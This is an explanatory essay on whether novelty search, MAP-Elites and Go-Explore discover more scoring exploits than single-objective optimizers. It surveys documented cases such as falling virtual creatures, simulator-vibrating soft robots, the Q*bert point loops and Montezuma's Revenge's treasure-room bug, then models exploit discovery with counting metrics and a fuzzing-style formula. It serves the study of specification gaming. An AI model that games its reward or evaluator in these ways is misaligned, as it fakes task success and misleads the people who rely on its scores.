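# Does diversity pressure multiply the exploits an optimizer discovers?

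## How optimizers exploit their scores and how search for variety works

An optimizer is a program that searches a large set of candidate solutions for those that score highest on some measure. The candidates may be robot designs, computer programs or neural network settings, and the measure may be a robot's speed or the share of tests a program passes. Engineers use optimizers when a good solution is easier to judge than to construct. Optimizers select candidates by score alone, so a candidate that earns a high score through a fault in the scoring fares as well as one that does the job.

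Most optimizers look for a single best solution. Since the late 2000s, researchers in evolutionary computation have also developed methods that reward variety. Some look for behavior unlike any seen before, and others keep the best solution of each type. Diversity pressure is any rule that rewards or preserves solutions for differing from those already found. It changes which candidates the optimizer tries and keeps, so it may also change how many scoring faults the optimizer finds and how soon.

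### What an exploit is

An exploit is a solution that scores well through a flaw in the evaluation, in a way the designers did not intend. The evaluator is everything that turns a candidate solution into a score: the scoring formula, the simulator that runs the candidate, and the test harness, which is the software that launches the candidate and records the result. The flaw can be in any of these parts. Under diversity pressure, it can also be in the diversity measure, which determines whether a candidate counts as different from the others.

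Four invented cases show how optimizers can exploit flaws in different parts of their setup. A route planner for delivery vans is scored on the average time per delivered parcel. It improves its score by leaving remote parcels in the van, because the formula ignores undelivered parcels. A simulated robot is scored on the distance it travels. It starts with one foot slightly below the floor, and the physics software corrects the overlap by throwing it across the room. In this case the fault is in the simulator, not the scoring formula. A test harness counts a test as failed only when the program reports an error, so a program that never finishes passes every test. A search for varied tunes compares them only by length, so it fills its collection with one tune followed by longer and longer silences.

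An exploit's mechanism is the underlying flaw it uses, and many solutions can share the same mechanism. A two-legged robot and a six-legged robot that both launch themselves from below the floor look very different, but a single correction to the physics software would stop both.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, researchers call much the same thing reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two kinds: flaws in the reward, which the designer has to revise, and bugs or omissions in the environment, which the designer has to repair. The two kinds overlap because reward and environment define the task together. With the delivery planner, for example, a designer could change the reward by penalizing undelivered parcels or change the environment by forbidding vans to return loaded. *Detecting Proxy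 Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses six categories, one of which is environment bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examines flaws in the harness for language models that learn from automatically checked answers. A checker that runs only the tests visible to the model, or that accepts printed text as proof of correctness, can reward incorrect code.

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition of an unhackable reward. The reward a designer writes down is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward, which is what the designer cares about. Most practical rewards fail this test to some degree, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Because the definition describes a pair of reward functions rather than particular solutions, it can establish that a harmful gap exists but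 not how many exploits an optimizer will find in it. That number depends on how the optimizer searches.

### Single-objective search and deceptive objectives

Single-objective search keeps and varies whatever scores highest on one measure. Evolutionary algorithms, the source of most work on diversity pressure, do this by loose analogy with breeding. They run each candidate in a population through an evaluator to get a score, called its fitness, then copy the higher scorers with small random changes, called mutations, and repeat. The algorithm receives only the score, with no information about how the candidate achieved it.

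Mouret and Clune (2015) observe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that searches of this kind tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even when they include the usual methods for keeping a population varied. Settling early does the most damage when the objective is deceptive, meaning that improving the score leads the search away from the best solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011) illustrate deception in *Abandoning Objectives* with a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the most direct way to escape, but it doesn't work. The wearer has to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards.

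In their experiment, a small evolved neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot's fitness was a constant minus its distance from the goal at the end of the run. Walls made this measure misleading, since a robot stuck in a dead end near the goal outscored one that had covered half of the real route. On the harder of two mazes, search guided by this fitness succeeded in 3 of 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations each, while search with randomly assigned fitness succeeded in 4.

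A robot parked in the maze's dead end is close to an exploit, because it scores well for being near a goal it cannot reach. A robot that reaches the goal still gets the highest possible score, so a search that explores more widely can fix this problem. But when an exploit outscores every legitimate solution, wider exploration makes the optimizer more likely to find the exploit.

### Novelty search

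Lehman and Stanley's answer to deception was to drop the objective. Novelty search rewards a candidate only for the distance between its behavior and behaviors seen before. The designer first chooses a behavior descriptor, the numbers that say how a solution behaves; for the maze these were the two coordinates of the robot's final position. The algorithm then compares each candidate *x* with the current population and with an archive, a stored set of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. The novelty of *x* is its mean distance to the *k* nearest of these:

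ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

The symbols μ₁ to μₖ stand for the *k* nearest behaviors, and dist is a measure of difference that the designer chooses to suit the task. Suppose *k* is 2 and three robots in a corridor have stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres from the start. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 0.5. Another that stops at 6 metres is 3 and 4 metres from its two nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 3.5. The robot at 6 metres is more likely to become a parent of the next generation, whether or not the goal lies in that direction. If its novelty also exceeds a set threshold, it enters the archive, where it lowers the novelty of every later robot that stops nearby.

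On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 evaluations on average. On the easier maze, both methods succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations and fitness-guided search about 56,000. Lehman and Stanley explain that novelty search does not wander endlessly because many different networks drive the robot into the same corner, so there are far fewer distinct behaviors than candidates. Once the search has tried the ways of getting stuck, it rewards only robots that get unstuck.

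Novelty search's success in the maze depended on its outer walls. When two of them were removed, robots could drift into the empty space outside, where each new stopping point counted as novel but gave the search no information about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-guided search in 2 of 100, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Novelty search with local competition

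Novelty search does not reward quality, which matters when the descriptor is only weakly related to performance. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures to travel as far as possible, and described each body by its height, mass and number of active joints. Rewarding only new bodies produced varied creatures that could not move. Adding a global reward for travel distance produced creatures that moved, but runs generally converged on a single body plan. The winning plan may depend on the simulator. Lehman and Stanley point out that one physics engine might favor four legs and another a worm.

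Their remedy was to let each creature compete only with creatures like it. The algorithm already finds a creature's 15 nearest neighbors to compute its novelty. It now also counts how many of them travel less far, and that count is the creature's second score. A tall, light creature that covers 2 metres and beats 12 of its neighbors scores 12, while a squat one that covers 20 metres but beats only 5 of its neighbors scores 5. The algorithm keeps novelty and the local count separate, and one creature outranks another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The experiment also included a measure that protected creatures with uncommon genome sizes.

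Over 15 runs of each method, novelty combined with global competition found the creatures that travelled farthest. Local competition found creatures that travelled about as far as those found by fitness alone. It also spread over the body types as widely as novelty alone, and it came closest to the best known performance for each type. A typical run ended with worm-like, one-legged and four-legged movers all in the same population.

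Novelty search with local competition was the earliest example of quality-diversity search, which looks for many solutions that behave differently, each the best possible of its type.

### MAP-Elites

The other main quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, which Mouret and Clune describe. It replaces neighborhoods with a fixed grid. The designer chooses a score and a behavior descriptor, then cuts each dimension of the descriptor into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell, or niche, in which solutions compete only with each other. The best solution so far in a cell is its elite, and the grid of elites is the archive. The algorithm fills some cells with randomly generated solutions and then repeats this loop:

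1. Pick an occupied cell at random, all with equal probability, and copy its elite.
2. Mutate the copy.
3. Run the mutated copy in the evaluator, and record its score and its descriptor.
4. Look up the cell to which the descriptor belongs.
5. Store the newcomer if the cell is empty or if it outscores the present elite. Otherwise discard it.

For example, suppose a simulated robot's score is the distance it travels in ten seconds. The descriptor has two dimensions, height (short, medium or tall) and mass (light or heavy), which gives six cells. After the random start, three cells hold elites: a short, light robot that travels 2.0 metres; a medium-height, light one that travels 3.0 metres; and a medium-height, heavy one that travels 1.0 metre. Three turns of the loop might then run as follows.

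| Turn | Parent | Newcomer | Result | Cells filled | Sum of elites' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 3 of 6 | 6.0 |
| 1 | medium, light, 3.0 m | tall, light, 1.5 m | cell empty, newcomer stored | 4 of 6 | 7.5 |
| 2 | medium, heavy, 1.0 m | medium, heavy, 0.8 m | below 1.0 m, newcomer discarded | 4 of 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | tall, light, 1.5 m | tall, light, 6.0 m | above 1.5 m, elite replaced | 4 of 6 | 12.0 |

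Suppose that the robot in turn 3 travels 6 metres because its longer leg starts below the floor and the physics software throws it, which makes it a simulator exploit. Its parent is the tall robot from turn 1, which travelled half as far as its own parent. The plainest single-objective search keeps only the best candidate, so it would have discarded the tall robot. MAP-Elites kept it because its cell was empty. After turn 3, though, MAP-Elites picks the thrown robot as the next parent one time in four, while a plain single-objective search that had found the same robot would breed from it every time.

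### Coverage and QD-score

The last two columns of the table show the usual measures of a quality-diversity search. Coverage is the share of cells that a run fills. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, since a robot that is both very tall and very light may not exist. Nobody knows that number in advance, so they estimate it by counting every cell that any run of any algorithm has filled. The QD-score, the main measure in *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016), is the sum of the elites' scores, with empty cells counting as zero.

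Full coverage does not guarantee a high QD-score. On an easy maze in Pugh and colleagues' experiments, three runs of MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 cells, but their QD-scores were about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000. Many cells held robots that had never left the dead end around the starting point. Neither measure separates legitimate solutions from exploits. In the worked example, the QD-score rose by 4.5 in turn 3 entirely because of a fault in the physics software.

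Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) object in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* that both measures also depend on how the designer draws the grid. Dividing each dimension into five ranges gives 25 cells with two dimensions and 15,625 with six. With more cells, fewer candidates compete for each, so the pressure toward quality weakens. Their version fixes the number of regions beforehand, however many dimensions the descriptor has.

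The choice of dimensions also matters. Pugh and colleagues ran searches on two difficult mazes with two descriptors: where the robot stopped, and which way it mostly faced in each fifth of its run. Every search that used only the facing direction made less progress toward the goal than plain fitness-guided search, while every search that used the stopping point made more. A robot can face in every combination of directions without leaving the first dead end. Diversity pressure thus favors variety in whatever the descriptor measures, and the choice of descriptor probably also affects which flaws in an evaluator the search can reach.

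### Two opposed expectations

Mouret and Clune wanted MAP-Elites to map what is possible by finding the best solution of each type, and they expected the search for one type to help with others. Their tests partly supported this expectation. In a task with small neural networks, 20 runs of MAP-Elites beat single-objective search on both coverage and best score. In a task with simulated soft robots, it covered far more of the map, but its best robot was not significantly better. The data are preliminary, and the soft-robot task had five to eight finished runs per method.

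One can argue from these mechanics that diversity pressure will find more exploits. Designers test an evaluator on the solutions they expect, so its remaining flaws are likely to lie among unexpected ones, and an optimizer that rewards or preserves unusual solutions uses more of its evaluations on those. It also keeps low-scoring solutions that may be the only route to a flaw. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites in the neural-network task, the lineages passed through distant parts of the map, although most single steps were short. Single-objective search also finds exploits, such as simulated creatures that gain speed by falling over, but it tends to stay at an exploit once it finds one.

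Diversity pressure could also make an optimizer miss exploits, because it spreads the evaluation budget over many kinds of solution. The soft-robot map had 16,384 cells, and MAP-Elites produced about 1.4 million offspring, or fewer than 90 per cell of a full map. Single-objective search can use nearly all of such a budget to refine one line of descent. MAP-Elites did significantly worse than the other methods on the quality of the cells that each method filled, which Mouret and Clune attributed to spreading evaluations over many more cells. If an exploit needs long refinement before it raises the score, a thinly spread search may never reach it. Novelty search does not reward high scores at all, so an exploit of the scoring formula survives only as long as its behavior is new. Such a search may find many flaws but exploit each one less.

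Both expectations can hold at once, because one concerns how many flaws a search encounters and the other concerns how far it pushes each flaw. The number of exploits can also depend on whether we count solutions or mechanisms.

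## Reports from virtual creatures, soft robots and games

Researchers in evolutionary computation long shared stories of exploits by word of mouth, because a bug that spoiled an experiment rarely fitted into the paper about it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results and sorts them into four groups. Two of the groups contain exploits, one of scores that failed to capture the designer's intent and the other of bugs in simulators or other software. Most of these exploits came from single-objective search. Reports from searches under diversity pressure are fewer, and most come from other papers.

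### Creatures and soft robots bred for one score

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, published a set of virtual creatures built from connected blocks, each with a small neural network that turned its joints. The bodies and networks evolved together. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and stiff and to fall over, and some added a somersault to keep moving.

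A creature that starts upright has potential energy, and the score counted the distance it covered while falling. Suppose a rigid pole 10 metres tall topples about its foot. Its center moves 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over the trial. Each small increase in height raises the score a little, so a search for the highest score can easily progress toward taller creatures. Sims fixed this by letting each creature fall and settle before scoring began.

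Sims's simulator also had faults. It modeled swimming with Euler's method, which advances motion in small steps and treats forces as constant within each step. The errors are small in ordinary movement but build up when parts move fast. Some swimmers twitched small body parts rapidly and gained enough energy from the errors to reach impossible speeds. Creatures evolved for jumping exploited a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air when the corners of two of their own parts touched in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Walking, swimming and jumping each led to a different exploit, but Sims supplied that variety himself by changing the task.

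Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with another simulator, wanted creatures that jump. He first scored them on the highest point their center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its center of gravity was already high. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest, which a motionless tower could not raise. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. Krcah watched them and saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, the creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the head came down. Lehman and colleagues don't describe a third version of the score.

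In a chemistry project, too, one repair led to another exploit. William Punch, a computer scientist, and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, and the next search produced a solution that broke a different physical law. Krcah introduced his second flaw when he changed the score, so no search under the first score could have exposed it. The second flaw in the energy model, by contrast, was probably there from the beginning, masked by the overlapping atoms. A search that keeps the best solution of each type might have exposed both flaws in one run if its behavior descriptor put the two arrangements in different niches.

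Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of small deformable cubes called voxels, to travel as far as possible. To save computing time, their simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb that gave bodies with more voxels shorter steps, on the assumption that they were less stable. Evolution produced bodies of only a few voxels, which the simulator advanced in long steps. Within one step, the lowest voxels could sink into the ground before the software registered a collision. The software then pushed them back up, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping where a body touches the ground, and adjusted the time-step rule.

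Cheney's search included a mild diversity pressure. His team used NEAT, a method for breeding neural networks that in its standard form also protects genetically unusual networks. This protection acts on genomes, and it did little to vary the robots' bodies. According to Mouret and Clune, most robots within a run looked alike, and the variety that Cheney's team displayed came from separate runs. Lehman and colleagues mention no rule favoring variety in the work of Sims or Krcah, but their accounts are too short to exclude one.

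### Games played for points

NERO, a video game released in 2005, evolves the player's robots while the game runs. Players put walls in the robots' way to teach them to go around. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and carried them straight up the walls. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls.

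In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs played five-in-a-row against each other on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, tended to open with a move very far away. The opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Because the score depended on beating these opponents, they were part of the evaluator, and the flaw was in them.

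*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports the best-documented game case. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an evolution strategy, a simple algorithm from the 1970s, to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. The algorithm makes 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, plays one game with each, and moves to a weighted average of the 50 best. It does not reward variety. They trained three times on each game, then played 30 test games with each final network.

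In Q\*bert, the player hops across a pyramid of platforms to complete each level. One network collected some points and then stopped working on the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed it and died. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so the network kept repeating the cycle. Lehman and colleagues instead report that a bug keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. In their account the program is faulty, whereas in the first the game works as programmed but its scoring is too generous.

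Another network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug and report no repair. The network did not trigger it reliably, and 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score. The other eight games produced nearly all of its average of 263,242 points. The final networks of the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points. A single game near a million would have lifted either average above 30,000, so only one of the three runs ended with a network that used the bug.

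In other games the same algorithm converged on much weaker strategies. Most runs on Seaquest, a submarine game, ended with a network that dives to the bottom and fires left and right until its oxygen runs out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that training runs with the same settings but different random starts often reached very different scores. Repeated runs of a single-objective search therefore produce some variety without diversity pressure, so a fair comparison has to give both kinds of search the same total budget.

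Some Atari exploits require hardly any exploration. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) roughly classifies the games by how hard they are to explore. In one group, which includes Beam Rider, Kangaroo and Krull, a simple learner that usually takes the best action it knows and occasionally a random one reaches a high score without achieving the game's stated objective. Montezuma's Revenge is in the hardest group because its rewards are rare. When an exploit is close to ordinary play, searching for the highest score is enough to find it, and diversity pressure adds little.

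### What turned up in MAP-Elites archives

For their soft-robot test, Mouret and Clune reused the task and simulator from Cheney's team. A robot fits inside a block of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels, and its score is the distance it travels in ten seconds. The map sorts robots by the share of the block they fill and by how much of the body is bone, a stiff material. Mouret and Clune noticed a long, thin strip of high scores in the column where robots fill about 7 percent of the block. The robots in this strip are upright sheets one voxel thick, and their composition varies gradually along it from all muscle to mostly bone. Mouret and Clune attribute their speed to "some quirk of the simulator" that favors sheets over thicker bodies.

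They did not find the cause of the quirk or fix it. If it is an error in the physics, as their wording suggests, the sheets are exploits. The vibrating robots from Cheney's team also had few voxels, so the time-step rule may again be the cause, but nobody has reported testing this.

The strip stands out in each of their maps. Mouret and Clune guess that traditional optimizers might need hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal it. Two controls in their experiment could have tested this. One searched for speed alone, and the other also rewarded each robot for its distance from all the others on the map's two dimensions. They do not report whether either control produced sheets. Both controls put their evaluations into very few cells, even though one rewarded difference, so diversity pressure alone doesn't guarantee a broad search.

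Mouret and Clune report no exploits in their two other tasks, where there were fewer ways to exploit the evaluator. In one, neural networks had to recognize patterns and were scored on all 256 possible inputs. In the other, a real robot arm made the movements, so there was no simulator to exploit.

Two of the stories in Lehman and colleagues' collection also involve MAP-Elites. One, about a six-legged robot that walks without its feet, is relevant to the diversity measure. In the other, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. The researchers disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and they expected only clumsy pushing. MAP-Elites found a movement in which the arm pushes the box toward its own base, then sweeps across the table so fast that the box forces the fingers apart and lodges between them. The arm could then carry the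 box to a wide range of places. This is a borderline exploit, because the arm got around the handicap but still did the task being scored.

Optimizers evidently don't need diversity pressure to get around a disabled part, since search for a single score has produced a similar result. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to steer a simulated arm to a target when evolution began taking five times as long. A bug in a new version of the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved networks turned the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that the momentum rotated the whole robot, and repeated this until the arm reached the target.

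### Go-Explore and the treasure room

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) applied an algorithm based on MAP-Elites to Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player searches a maze of rooms for keys and treasure and may need hundreds of actions between rewards. Its niches, called cells, are situations in the game. In the simplest version, a cell is the screen image reduced to 11 × 8 gray pixels, so that similar situations share a cell. A cell's elite is the sequence of moves that reaches it with the most points, or the shortest such sequence if there is a tie. The algorithm picks a cell, favoring those it has seldom tried, restores the game to that point and explores from there with random moves.

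Of 100 runs, 57 completed the first level. In 51 of these, the highest-scoring sequence used a bug that game enthusiasts had already listed as the "treasure room curse". The treasure room is the last room of a level, and the game normally moves the player on after a while. A particular sequence of actions prevents this, and gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues left the game unchanged, but before training a neural network on the best sequences, they discarded every sequence that ended on a lower level than the highest in its archive. This removes the exploit because a player under the curse can never reach the next level.

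A second version of the algorithm defined cells by the player's position, the room, the level and the keys in hand, and it preferred to explore from the highest level reached so far. All 50 runs of this version completed at least seven levels, so they passed through treasure rooms repeatedly, but none of their highest-scoring sequences used the bug. They scored more by continuing through the game, with an average best score of 148,220, against 57,439 for the picture-based version. In this comparison, a better-informed descriptor and a rule that favored progress together kept the exploit out of the highest-scoring sequences. Ecoffet and colleagues write only that these runs spent less time on the bug, so some sequences in the archives may still have used it.

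Plain learning algorithms could not have found this exploit. In up to 22 billion game frames, none of them had completed the first level, and the best method that rewarded visits to unfamiliar situations had completed it in 10 percent of its runs. Go-Explore found the bug because it could reach the treasure room. Its results don't show how often a single-objective search would use the bug if it started at the treasure room door.

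The later paper *First return, then explore* (2020) describes two more faults in the Atari version of the game. In the first, the score returns to zero when it passes one million, and the test software then records a reward of minus one million. This penalty gave the optimizer nothing to exploit, and the researchers patched the fault. An overflow can also help an optimizer, as one did in a simulated aircraft-landing system in Lehman and colleagues' collection. The second fault stops a player on the last life from moving to the next level. It affected a version of Go-Explore that trained a network to return to earlier cells. Losing a life didn't reduce the score, so the network learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or back to a room's entrance, and it often reached the treasure room on its last life. The researchers responded by ending each game at the first death.

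The free deaths resemble the Q\*bert network's trick of trading a life for points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let games continue after a death so that networks could learn strategies spanning several lives. The single-objective search and the quality-diversity search both found strategies that sacrificed lives when the evaluator allowed it.

A more recent search for unfamiliar situations, described in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), found a previously unknown bug in the same game. It is a tree search, which grows a branching set of possible continuations and extends the branches where its uncertainty is highest. In the middle room of each level, a player carrying the key who jumps left from the rope and touches the platform with the rolling skull loses the key and collects a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a delay, so the player can fetch it and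 repeat the loop forever without leaving the level. To detect the bug, the researchers first check whether the player is in the middle room by comparing a small patch of the screen with stored images. Two searches that favor unfamiliar situations have each found a different way to score unlimited points in this game, which is decades old and a standard test of exploration.

### The cases by type of search

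| Type of search | Case | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Sims, walking | falling counts as travel | creature settles before scoring |
| Single score | Sims, swimming | errors in calculating fast motion | patch to the simulator |
| Single score | Sims, jumping | collisions between a creature's own corners throw it upward | patch to the simulator |
| Single score | Krcah, first score | standing tall counts as jumping | new score |
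| Single score | Krcah, second score | turning upside down counts as jumping | none reported |
| Single score, some protection of genetic variety | Cheney, soft robots | small bodies get long time steps and sink into the floor | larger bodies, more damping, new time-step rule |
| Single score | NERO | robots can walk up walls | patch to the game |
| Single score | Five-in-a-row | distant moves crash the opponents | none reported |
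| Single score | Q\*bert, baiting the enemy | a death pays for itself | none reported |
| Single score | Q\*bert, blinking platforms | the level never ends | none reported |
| MAP-Elites | Soft robots, thin sheets | unidentified quirk of the simulator | none reported |
| MAP-Elites | Disabled gripper | the box can force the fingers open | none reported |
| Go-Explore, picture cells | Treasure room curse | the level never ends | affected sequences discarded |
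| Go-Explore, trained network | Sacrificed lives | deaths cost nothing | game ends at first death |
| Uncertainty-guided tree search | Key loop | one key can earn rewards repeatedly | check for the middle room |

Single-score searches account for more of the reported exploits than searches under diversity pressure do, and the flaws they exploit are at least as varied. The cases under diversity pressure come from three robot and game settings, and each involves one mechanism.

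None of these papers reports exploit coverage, the share of niches in which the search has found an exploit, so they don't establish whether quality-diversity search finds exploits across many niches, as one might expect. The soft-robot map comes closest to showing this. The sheets in its strip differ greatly in composition, so one quirk shows up in many cells, but the strip is one of the map's 128 columns and contains less than 1 percent of the cells. The box-moving arm probably used its forced grip for many places on the table, though Lehman and colleagues give no number.

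The treasure room suggests the opposite pattern. A player under the curse cannot leave the room, so sequences that use the bug can only lead to cells that show the room. The runs visited 35 rooms on average, so the exploit probably occupied a small part of each successful archive, though it took first place in most of them. It won 51 times out of 57 because of its score, but the number of niches it reached depends on where a player can go after triggering the bug.

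Lehman and Stanley's 2011 experiment with virtual creatures also cannot show whether diversity pressure multiplies exploits, because its measures of distance and variety would count a creature that slid by exploiting a physics fault the same way as one that walked.

### What 32 anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone whose story they selected became a co-author. These first-hand accounts are good evidence that exploits occur in every part of an evaluator and in the work of experienced researchers, but poor evidence of how often they occur. An exploit entered the collection only if someone noticed it, was surprised by it and remembered it, and the organizers then liked it. People had no reason to submit runs in which the search did what its designer wanted, and nobody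 counted those runs.

Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their examples that surprise is common in digital evolution. They also propose a survey to measure how often researchers experience it, which would supply the missing denominator. Without that denominator, we can't infer much about diversity pressure from the lengths of the two lists. Suppose researchers had run 1,000 single-score projects and 50 with diversity pressure, and 10 single-score projects and 5 diversity projects had produced a published exploit. The single-score list would be twice as long, but the rate would be 1 percent for single-score projects and 10 percent for the others. The real numbers are unknown, but single-score search was in use long before diversity pressure.

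The collection also has no matched controls, which would be pairs of searches with the same evaluator and budget, one with diversity pressure and one without. The two robot arms that worked around a disabled part come from different laboratories and decades and had different tasks. Go-Explore's two versions are more closely matched, but both use diversity pressure, and they differ in both their cells and their selection rule.

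Exploits may also go unnoticed in an archive. A single-score search usually ends with one winner, and someone watches it move, which is how Krcah discovered his somersaulting poles. A MAP-Elites run can end with thousands of elites, and few researchers watch them all. The thin sheets attracted attention because they formed a visible strip on the map. A single exploiting robot in an ordinary region would have been much easier to miss. Exploits that researchers do notice may still go unpublished. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. A quality-diversity search may therefore have produced exploits even if the paper about it mentions none.

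## What counts as one exploit, and how many a search can be expected to find

The thin sheets in Mouret and Clune's soft-robot map are many exploits if we count robots, but probably only one if we count flaws. Whether diversity pressure produces "more exploits" can therefore depend on which we count.

### Four ways to count exploits

Suppose a search evaluates 1,000 simulated robots and keeps the best one in each cell of a 5 × 5 grid of height and mass. The physics software has two faults. It throws forward any robot that starts with a foot below the floor, which helps 117 robots, and it gives extra speed to robots that twitch, which helps 3. The first of these 120 exploiting robots appears at evaluation 80. When the search ends, thrown robots occupy 10 cells and a twitching robot occupies 1.

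| Quantity | Value here | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct mechanisms | 2 | number of faults to repair |
| Niches holding an exploit | 11 of 25 | part of the archive that is unusable |
| Share of all solutions that are exploits | 12 percent | part of the budget spent on exploits |
| Evaluations until the first exploit | 80 | how soon the designer could notice a fault |

These quantities can change separately. If the search bred another 1,000 thrown robots, the share of exploits would rise from 12 to 56 percent, but the designer would still have two faults to repair.

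The number of niches holding an exploit also depends on the grid. If the designer halves the width of every range, the grid has 10 × 10 cells, and each old cell becomes four. Thrown robots that filled 10 cells can now fill about 40, given enough evaluations, although the search has discovered nothing new.

Exploit coverage, which is a share, is steadier. The thrown robots cover 40 percent of either grid. But coverage also changes with grid size if the exploit produces only one behavior. *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) used a maze in which robots scored higher the less energy they spent, so standing still earned the best possible score. A robot that never moves always ends in the starting cell, which is 4 percent of a 5 × 5 grid and 1 percent of a 10 × 10 grid.

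Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, call choosing a suitable resolution notoriously difficult. A comparison between search methods at least needs the same grid for all of them. To compare ordinary coverage, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, laid one grid of 50 × 50 cells over the results of five methods, none of which used a grid to search. They reported coverage separately from how evenly each method filled the cells, because a figure that combines the two can be the same for searches with different coverage.

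An archive can also hide mechanisms. If a thrown robot and a slower twitching robot are assigned to the same cell, the archive discards the twitching one. A designer who inspects only the final archive would miss the second fault, which the search had found. Counting mechanisms requires a log of the candidates the search evaluated.

To decide which exploits share a mechanism, one can repair a single fault as narrowly as possible and run the exploits again. Those that lose their advantage used that fault. A broad repair is less informative because it may fix several faults at once. Cheney's team made three changes to stop their soft robots from vibrating, so their repair doesn't show whether the robots used one fault or several. The test is worth running because counting exploits and counting mechanisms can give very different totals, as in an audit of reward models (neural networks that score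 another model's output) where many niches shared one mechanism.

### A model of how searches discover mechanisms

Software testers face a similar problem, because one bug can cause many crashes. They often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds many random inputs to another program to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a rain forest, where each input is an insect caught at random and each distinct behavior of the program is a species. In a search that produces exploits, each candidate corresponds to an insect and each mechanism to a species.

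The comparison leads to a simple formula, which Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, use to explain how testing scales. Suppose a candidate shows mechanism *j* with probability pⱼ. It then fails to show the mechanism with probability 1 − pⱼ, and *n* independent candidates all fail to show it with probability (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. The search therefore finds the mechanism at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. Adding these probabilities for all *m* mechanisms gives the average number found after *n* evaluations:

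M(n) = [1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] + [1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ] + … + [1 − (1 − pₘ)ⁿ]

If no candidate shows two mechanisms at once, the average number of evaluations until the first exploit is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities.

This example uses an evaluator that can be exploited through four mechanisms, with probabilities invented for illustration. In the first case, search guided by the score often finds the strongest exploit, because the score leads toward it, and rarely finds the others. In the second, spread search, which represents search under diversity pressure, finds all four equally often. In the third, the score is deceptive and leads guided search away from the strongest exploit.

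| | Guided search | Spread search | Guided search, deceptive slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the strongest mechanism | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Probability of each of the other three | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Average evaluations until the first exploit | 25 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Average number of exploits in 1,000 candidates | 41 | 20 | 1 |
| Mechanisms found after 100 evaluations | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
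| Mechanisms found after 1,000 evaluations | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
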